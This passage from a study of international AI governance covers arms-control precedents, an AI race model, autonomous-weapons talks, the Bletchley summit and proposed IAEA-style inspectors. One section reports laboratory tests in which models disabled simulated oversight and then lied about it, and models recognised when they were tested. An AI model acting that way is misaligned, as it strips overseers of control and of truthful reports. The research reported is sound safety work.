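In every agreement that worked well, the other parties were likely to detect a serious breach. Aircraft could sample fallout, naval officers could see a ship cutting across their bows, and the INF Treaty let inspectors into missile bases. The Biological Weapons Convention provided no comparable way to detect breaches. Breaches of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were easier to detect than that, but harder than under the successful agreements. Its most embarrassing failure was in Iraq, where the violations took place at sites inspectors were not examining.

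The successful agreements also required little sacrifice compared with the danger. The test ban let the superpowers go on designing warheads, and the naval agreement did not require either side to give up a ship. The INF Treaty did require each side to destroy modern weapons, but both kept thousands of others. CFCs were profitable, but their makers could replace them. Baruch, by contrast, asked Stalin to forgo the most powerful weapon in the world while his rival still had it. The order of steps therefore matters too. Under the INF Treaty, both sides destroyed their missiles over the same three years, so neither had to trust the other for long.

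Equality seems to matter less than one might expect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty openly favours five countries, and most of the others joined anyway because they got something in return and did not want their neighbours to have the bomb. Penalties for countries that stayed out were central only to the ozone treaty.

Several of these agreements made existing weapons less dangerous or kept them from spreading to smaller countries, but none stopped a great power from acquiring a weapon it badly wanted and did not yet have. Anyone who wants to prevent superintelligence from being built therefore lacks a precedent among these cases. Seven or eight cases are too few to prove a general rule, and most come from a single rivalry.

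## Killer robots and the idea of an AI race, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 AI was still mainly a research field. Its best-known result that year was AlexNet, a program that labelled photographs far more accurately than its rivals. Ten years later the United States was restricting China's supply of advanced chips, in large part to stay ahead in AI. Researchers, politicians and journalists had begun calling AI development a race well before anyone could say what the winner would get. During the same decade diplomats in Geneva held the first sustained UN talks on a use of AI. The subject was autonomous weapons, which most people knew only from films such as *The Terminator*.

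### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyzed how a race to build AI would affect safety. They assumed that the first true AI would be extremely powerful and that a careless team could cause a disaster by building it.

The model has *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI succeeds with probability equal to that team's *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

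A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is large, taking more risks seldom changes who wins. If it is close to zero, risk-taking decides who wins, and every team abandons its precautions.

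In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, since researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. If all *n* teams are equally careful, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it. It also adds a risk of ε in the cases it would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both make a disaster more likely.

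How safely the teams act depends on what they know. A team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams therefore take more risk, because they would rarely win by being careful. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, again up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a leader with a close rival chooses very little safety. At that level, the runner-up would have to take too much risk to overtake the leader.

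The formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Full openness is usually the worst, though it can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the bottom row. Adding teams nearly always increases the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a larger field is more likely to contain a strong team. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, going from two teams to five lowers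 the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent.

This looks like an argument for secrecy, but Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can sustain pacing only if they can't hide their newest AI models for long. In the race model, the teams have no agreement to monitor and no option to stop, so information mainly shows a team how close its rivals are. Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to catch cheats. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warned that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. In any case, companies now publish test scores for each new model, so it would be hard to make them as ignorant of each other's progress as they were in 2013.

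They recommended reducing enmity by building trust and sharing technology, and reducing the number of teams by merging them. OpenAI's 2018 Charter made a similar promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first.

### AlphaGo and the national plans

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. Huge numbers of Chinese viewers followed the match. In May 2017 the program beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, and the authorities stopped live coverage inside China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

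Two months after Ke's defeat, China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). AlphaGo probably added urgency, but it can't fully explain the plan. Chinese officials were already writing AI policies before Ke's match, and the plan resembles reports that the Obama White House published in October 2016. The State Council also called for AI laws, ethical standards and international cooperation, which got less attention abroad than the target for 2030.

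In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Congress created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, and President Trump launched an American AI Initiative in early 2019. The commission reported in 2021 that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and it urged the government to raise non-military spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. It also proposed that the United States, Russia and China each affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi did so in 2024.

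In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Both governments had therefore committed to competing in AI before most people had used the kind they now mainly compete over.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that calling AI a race was itself dangerous. Making AI broadly beneficial takes long consultation among many groups, and talk of a race makes such consultation look like a delay that helps the enemy. It also encourages people to see foreign researchers as a threat. If a real race followed, the competitors would be tempted to cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of conflict would grow. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that promoted collaboration.

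In the race model's terms, they claim that hostile talk raises *e*. Talk can also mislead governments about who is ahead. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour and expanded the American missile force as president, although satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the United States was well ahead.

One objection is that the rivalry is real and politicians are only describing it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted part of this, acknowledging that companies were competing for a small pool of talented researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals. *The Great AI Game*, from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, goes further and calls AI "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. It argues that other countries can only choose how they depend on foreign suppliers. If coming second is worth little, the United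 States and China will still be tempted to race even if their politicians use friendlier language.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's objection was stronger in 2018 than it is today, because AI then offered no decisive military or economic prize, and the way people talked about it could still shape what governments planned. But it is very hard to show that the talk caused any particular policy, because China and the United States had commercial and military reasons to invest in AI whatever anyone called it. The race model also suggests that better relations have a limited effect. In the table, halving enmity removes the danger only in some of the cases where the teams know nothing about their capabilities.

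### Killer robots in Geneva

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch called on governments to ban them before armies deployed them, and the following April it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Governments began discussing the weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The convention offered one encouraging precedent, because its members had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely.

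The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots took its name from science fiction, and its opponents used this against it. The political scientist Charli Carpenter described accusations of "Hollywood paranoia" on the international-relations blog Duck of Minerva. At a conference, the roboticist Ronald Arkin said the coalition relied on "pathos" and "hype", and another expert, Nils Melzer, opened his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*.

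The larger difficulty was that the danger was not clearly shared. Campaigners feared that machines would kill civilians and that nobody would be held responsible. A government with a strong army could expect its enemies to suffer most of that harm. It had more reason to worry about the weapons spreading to terrorists, or about a malfunction starting a war.

*Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the non-profit Future of Life Institute, is about weapons that spread. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots showed it in Geneva in November 2017, when the formal expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons first met. In the film, an executive shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and kills by firing a tiny explosive charge into the skull. News reports then describe swarms of these drones murdering American senators and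 university students, and nobody knows who sent them. At the end, Russell tells viewers that the technologies already exist and only need to be combined.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, found the story misleading. He argued that people would develop defences, that governments had no reason to give terrorists such weapons in bulk, and that terrorists would ignore a treaty. Russell and his allies replied that a treaty would stop arms companies from mass-producing the drones, so terrorists would have far fewer to buy.

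Millions of people watched *Slaughterbots* online, but the diplomats did not change their positions. In April 2018 China said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons. The expert group agreed on eleven non-binding principles in 2019. At the next review conference, in 2021, governments again failed to begin negotiating a treaty.

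### Experiments on frightening stories

Carpenter had already tested whether the phrase "killer robots" was frightening the public and found that it was not. Americans' support for a ban campaign did not depend on whether a survey used the campaign's own name or called it an effort to ban "fully autonomous weapons". The phrase did seem to affect press coverage.

Kevin Young and Carpenter then studied the films with a survey, which they describe in Good Authority, a politics site. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which hit films and series they had seen from a list that included several about killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their opinions about autonomous weapons, so that science fiction was fresh in their minds, and the other half answered them afterwards. Young and Carpenter also tested the "killer robots" label again.

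Neither the reminder nor the label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted fans. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their fears. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons.

However, answering a survey question about *The Terminator* is a weak substitute for watching it. Most Americans had known such stories for decades, and an influence that had already reached everyone would not appear as a difference between the two halves of the sample. Young and Carpenter also did not choose who watched science fiction, so the fans may have disliked the weapons for the same reasons that they liked the films.

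Other research suggests that opposition depends on practical arguments. In *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz agreed with Carpenter that the public opposed autonomous weapons in principle, but found that support rose when he presented the weapons as more necessary. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experiment with a large American sample, found that attitudes depended significantly on whether people thought autonomous weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. If so, opposition could fade once a rival deployed autonomous weapons or the weapons became more accurate.

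Jones and Paris (2018) came closer to testing fiction itself in *It's the End of the World and They Know It*. They randomly assigned people either to read an extract from a dystopian novel and watch scenes from the film version, or to a comparison group. The first experiment involved 272 adults from an online work site and used *The Hunger Games* and *Divergent*, in which young people rebel against cruel governments. Two later experiments used *The Hunger Games* with about 700 people of college age. Participants rated how justified various actions against an unjust government would be, from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

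Across the three experiments, people who had seen *The Hunger Games* gave armed rebellion an average rating of 27, and those who had seen nothing gave it 20. For violent protest, the averages were 27 and 21. Ratings for civil disobedience barely differed. Jones and Paris found no evidence that the stories reduced trust in politicians, though many people expect dystopian fiction to do so.

They also checked whether violence alone explained the result. They report in Good Authority that violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films caused no significant change in the second experiment. In the third, some participants read and watched real news about Thai police attacking protesters with tear gas and water cannon. The news had little effect either, so the story seems to have mattered more than the violence or the fact that the events were real.

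The effect was modest. The seven-point rise was on a 100-point rating scale, not in the percentage of people who favoured rebellion, and the average participant still thought rebellion was rarely justified. In the third experiment, the differences from the group that saw nothing shrank to five points on both violent actions and were not statistically significant, even though Jones and Paris used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction. They measured opinions, not behaviour, and their samples were mostly young or recruited online.

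*Slaughterbots* tells a story with a clear lesson, so it is more like these extracts than like the reminder in Young and Carpenter's survey. It could well have shifted some viewers' opinions by a few points. But neither team tested the film, and diplomats follow instructions from governments that had already heard the arguments.

### The talks after the 2026 review conference

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that 163 countries voted on 29 October 2026 for a UN resolution on the subject. A group of seven countries wanted twenty-five days of negotiations and a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower schedule of fifteen days in each of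 the next two years.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers the weapons. The expert group will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome.

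The campaign counts 98 countries that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. They could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and no single country could then block it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties and would probably stay out of this one.

Verification would be difficult even if they joined. The same drone can attack with or without a human operator, and the difference may be a software setting that no inspector can see from outside. Armies also have a growing reason to let drones attack without an operator. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish an attack alone is more likely to hit its target.

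Treaties that bind only willing states can also lose members when a neighbour that never joined becomes threatening. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, announced that they would leave the landmine treaty.

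## From extinction warnings to the Bletchley Declaration, 2023

At the start of 2023, few people outside a small group of researchers took seriously the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. In late October, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted a warning about it in a speech. Within a week, 28 countries, including China and the United States, had agreed in the Bletchley Declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm, though none agreed to develop it more slowly.

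### The request for a pause

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model, on 14 March 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days later, signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories couldn't arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The organisers explained in the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw existing products.

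More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, signed too. The total eventually passed 31,000.

The signatories wanted every laboratory to stop and each to be able to check on the others, and they understood that this required coordination. But the letter included no method for checking. It listed as precedents technologies such as human cloning and inheritable changes to human genes, which were easier to give up because neither offered a country much economic or military power.

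No laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail. He added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but did not present this as a response to the letter. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and released it in December. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter's date, and launched it in July.

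The letter was more successful at attracting political attention. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law said they shared some of the letter's concerns and called for a global summit.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 300 people had signed before its release. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, none of whom had signed the pause letter. Bengio signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with him and had left Google that month to speak freely about AI's dangers. Signatories from China included Ya-Qin Zhang of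 Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The Center for AI Safety wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures took the most severe risks seriously. A public list of names is a good way to do that, because rivals who have signed can no longer assume that they alone are afraid. The heads of the three leading laboratories, who had not endorsed the pause, signed the statement. But it committed nobody to anything, so signing it was little evidence of what a company would give up to reduce the danger.

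The sentence nevertheless reached heads of government. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei a few days before its publication, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament in September, and Sunak quoted it on 26 October in a speech setting out his aims for the summit. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

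### Objections to the warnings

Some researchers thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. The pause letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days they publicly objected that the letter dwelt on an imagined future and neglected the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies. A writer in The Wire Science asked why the people who built and profited from AI were leading the call to focus on extinction, and suggested that one reason might be that warning about a hypothetical threat required far less sacrifice than dealing with existing harms.

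Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using survey experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who saw apocalyptic warnings remained concerned about present threats, and participants gave bias, misinformation and job losses priority over extinction whatever they had read. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both immediate harms and extinction. It doesn't settle whether politicians, who have limited time and money, can act on both.

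A second objection is that the warnings helped large companies. In May 2023 Altman suggested to the US Senate that the government license the most powerful models, and a licence is easier for a big company to obtain than for a small one. In October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying for rules that would keep out competitors. LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton but considered fears of extinction baseless. (His employer also had an interest in the matter, because Meta let anyone download its models and strict licensing could have ended that.)

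The lobbying theory fits some signatories poorly, since many were academics with no AI product to sell. OpenAI also later opposed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have imposed safety duties on the largest developers, which is odd for a company seeking protection through strict rules. The suggestion in The Wire Science is harder to dismiss, since the companies' leaders signed the statement that required nothing of them. Their warning could still be true even if they benefited from giving it.

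### *Mission: Impossible* and Biden's executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the British summit. It required developers to tell the government about any training run using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and to share their safety test results. The order also dealt with privacy, civil rights and workers' rights, so the White House was still addressing present harms despite alarm about the most powerful models.

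Many news outlets gave a film some of the credit for President Biden's executive order on AI. In *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, an AI called the Entity turns against its makers, sinks a submarine and kills the crew. The story came from an Associated Press article, *Biden signs executive order creating rules for artificial intelligence development* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), which also described how the president had prepared. His science advisers had discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more. He had questioned technology executives and campaigners, seen fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software copy a voice from three seconds of speech.

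Biden had watched the film one weekend at Camp David with Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff. Reed told the reporters that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film, implying that Biden had been worried before watching it.

In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, Daniel Drezner collected six headlines from outlets that had based whole stories on the anecdote. Drezner is a political scientist who has written a book about zombies and international relations, so he is open to the idea that fiction matters. According to the AV Club's headline, Biden "apparently" started to take AI seriously after the film, while The Times of London offered to explain how the film had "stoked" his fears. None of the six stories added anything about the order to what the Associated Press had reported. Drezner thought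 that the fake images and voices had affected Biden more than the film had, and that the film had perhaps affected Reed more than the president.

The dates support Drezner. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July 2023, and on 21 July the White House said it was already developing an executive order. Biden had also joined a White House meeting with the heads of AI companies in May. The film could still have made him more determined or increased his interest in AI that escapes control, which the order mentions. But Reed did not name any decision or passage that the film had changed.

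Anyone who hears that a film changed a policy should therefore find the first report of it, because later versions may add certainty without adding evidence. They should then check what officials were doing before they saw the film and whether they did anything differently afterwards. The claim about *WarGames* holds up better under these checks, because Reagan's question to his top general came before a policy change that fits it. In Biden's case, the surviving evidence is one aide's recollection, given to reporters at the time of the signing.

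### Inviting China

Sunak's government announced on 19 September 2023 that it had invited China to the summit. The timing was awkward because a parliamentary researcher had been accused of spying for Beijing (Heren, 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*). Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider, warning of China's "fundamentally different attitude".

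In a written answer to the UK Parliament, the government said it could not protect the British public from AI's risks, such as biological and cyber attacks, if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that it would be unsafe for China to have one method of ensuring safety and the rest of the world another. He said he thought it possible to bring everyone into "the same shared risks".

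About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States, and China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister of science and technology. Chinese officials attended on both days, but the South China Morning Post reported that they were not invited to one public meeting on AI's safety and security risks.

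### What the countries agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined in October 2024. The governments recognised "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", from the most capable AI models, but did not use the word "extinction". They named misuse and problems of control as possible causes and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

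The declaration was the first such warning about frontier AI that China and the United States had jointly endorsed. It was also broad enough for governments with different fears to accept. A government worried about terrorists using AI to make a virus could sign the same text as one worried about losing control of AI. The declaration shows that its signatories agreed some danger existed, but not that they agreed on its size. Whether countries would rather hold back or race depends on how large the danger is.

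The declaration does not limit what a country or company may build, and it provides for no inspections or penalties. The governments resolve to cooperate and to act "as appropriate", and they accept that their approaches may differ with "national circumstances". Their most definite promises are to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI and to meet again in 2024.

The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that some participants suggested going further by turning voluntary commitments into law, testing models during training as well as afterward, and treating powerful models as dangerous until their developers had shown them to be safe. Another proposal was for an infallible off-switch on any AI that ran critical infrastructure. The participants left all these ideas for the next summits, in South Korea and France. They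 expected considerably more powerful models within a year and spoke of a narrow window for action, but they did not ask anyone to delay those models.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on safety testing. The governments would develop their own capacity to test models, "depending on their circumstances", and the companies would let independent evaluators examine their next models. China was not part of this agreement.

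A weak first agreement can lead to a strong one. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer obliged its members to do little more than cooperate on research, and the Montreal Protocol set limits on CFCs two years later. The Bletchley governments also began with research, though their declaration was not a treaty.

After the summit, Chinese leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley, and Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for measures to prevent loss of human control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). In 2024 the Communist Party's long-term economic plan called for AI safety oversight and linked it to national security. It is hard to say whether the summit led to these calls, because Chinese scientists had been warning of the same dangers at home.

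### The first safety institutes

Britain used the summit to launch the first AI safety institute, a government body that tests frontier AI. The United States announced its own the same week. The British institute would study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control, and the companies at the summit promised to let it test their models before release.

The institutes gave governments staff who could examine a frontier model themselves, which most governments had lacked. Until then, ministers had mostly depended on the companies' descriptions of the risks. But the British institute had no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. It also could not check what a Chinese laboratory was doing, so it was of little use for verifying an agreement between rivals.

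### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also backed a report on the state of the science, which the British government asked Bengio to lead. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Governments nominate experts to an advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback and Bengio's team has full control of the text. The team can therefore write without diplomatic bargaining, and a government can nominate an expert without accepting the findings. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line.

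In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence of several cross-border dangers. During 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and state-linked attackers were already using AI, and it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Nobody can recall a model once its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. A country that restricts its own developers can still be harmed by a model that a foreign company releases.

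In their account, loss of control would require an AI system to have both the ability to escape oversight and the tendency to use it, and people to deploy the system somewhere that gave it the opportunity. They judged that existing systems lacked the necessary abilities but showed early signs of them. In laboratory tests, models that researchers had told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed until after release.

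Experts still disagreed widely about the risk. Some found human extinction plausible, while others thought that AI would never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, noted that agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that took a person about half an hour, and that the length of tasks agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Agents can now do much longer tasks, so the reassuring part of the group's assessment is already out of date.

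They also wrote that it was hard to say how capable AI would have to be before the chance of losing control justified mandatory precautions. Governments therefore have a better description of the danger but still face the kind of uncertain threshold under which Barrett and Dannenberg's players failed.

Bengio did not expect the report to lead quickly to a treaty. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that AI was advancing faster than the means of managing its risks, and that international coordination "can be informal". Even informal support had weakened by then. China nominated an expert for the 2026 edition. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to sign this one after commenting on drafts.

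## International institutions proposed for AI from 2023

Bengio's report gives governments a shared account of AI's dangers, but nobody has to act on it. Since 2023 researchers have proposed international bodies with more power, which would inspect data centres, ration chips or build advanced AI themselves. Most of the proposals copy an organisation that already deals with climate change, nuclear energy, aviation or particle physics. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) still uses the nuclear and climate bodies as reference points.

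A hypothetical case makes the proposals easier to compare. An American company tests an unreleased model and finds that it can do AI research alone, from forming hypotheses and writing code to running experiments and learning from the results. The company could set thousands of copies to work on its next model. This would be a large step in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Nobody outside the company knows about the result, and a Chinese rival may be a few months behind.

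### The first classification

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight jobs that an international body might do. Four concern technology: supporting safety research, building agreement about risks, developing frontier AI and giving countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, then grouped these jobs into four bodies:

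- A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps check compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced AI for countries that lack it, much as the Gavi alliance supplies vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would gather researchers and computing power for safety work.

Later proposals changed this scheme in two main ways. Several would have a joint laboratory build the most advanced AI, sometimes as the only lawful developer. Chip control, one of the eight jobs Ho and colleagues listed, became the basis of a separate kind of body, a club that would sell chips only to countries with adequate safety rules. Other classifications are possible. A 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos found seven models, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

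### A scientific panel

The commission's main model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The panel's 195 member governments nominate scientists, who work unpaid, and fund a small secretariat through voluntary contributions. The panel decides by consensus and has no power to limit emissions.

The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce a full set of reports because it reviews published research instead of doing its own, and because drafts go through several rounds of comments before governments approve the summaries line by line. Ho and colleagues note that one recent assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers. Governments can't easily dismiss summaries they have approved line by line, and climate science changes slowly enough for the reports to stay useful despite the delay. AI changes much faster. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can handle kept doubling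 every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in six years.

In the imaginary case, the company would probably tell a panel nothing, because it would have no duty to. A panel could help more beforehand, by getting scientists from many countries to agree on which test results should cause alarm. That would reduce uncertainty about where the danger begins, the kind of uncertainty that ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment.

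China and the United States would only have to let their scientists take part and accept the findings. Even this may be too much, since the United States declined to sign Bengio's 2026 report. Ho and colleagues doubted that a commission with broad political representation could build a consensus on AI. Climate scientists had a mature field to summarise, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023, and much of the best evidence is still inside companies. (The United Nations now has its own scientific panel on AI, which a later section covers.)

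### Inspectors

Proposals for an agency that sets standards and checks compliance are based on the regulation of either aviation or nuclear energy. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries, audits national regulators, not airlines. A similar AI agency would check whether the United States had and enforced adequate rules for models that can do research. Countries can already ban aircraft from places with poor safety oversight, and they could likewise refuse to import American AI if the United States failed the check, though few would find that easy.

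*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), that would monitor individual AI companies and large data centres. It would start with shared testing by the national AI safety institutes and gradually move towards inspections. The agency would also offer its members access to AI, much as the IAEA's statute commits it to spreading the benefits of atomic energy while preventing military use of its help (*The International Atomic Energy Agency*, NPT Briefing Book, 2026). The IAEA's members pay according to a scale based largely on their wealth, and a board of 35 countries takes most decisions by majority.

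Belfield thinks that inspectors could monitor AI chips even more easily than nuclear equipment. Each item on the main international list of sensitive nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training runs could need a five-gigawatt data centre, which would use as much power as a city of a million people and be hard to hide.

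However, fissile material is easier to track than chips and models. Inspectors can detect plutonium missing from a store, but a thief can copy a model file and leave the original in place. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same, while Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed standard falls about tenfold every two years. And the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions, train a new model or run thousands of artificial researchers. An agency could probably tell that a large training run had taken place, but it would have much more trouble tracking the finished model. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the nuclear agency's tools separately, which makes more sense than accepting or rejecting the whole analogy.

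Inspectors who counted chips would find nothing unusual in the imaginary case, because the company trained its model on declared chips in a declared data centre. They would have to test the model or require the company to report its own tests. A check just before release would come too late, since the company can use the model for research without releasing it. Belfield's plan allows for testing during training, which would help, but the inspectors would then know one of the most valuable commercial secrets in the world, and both governments would worry about whom the inspectors told.

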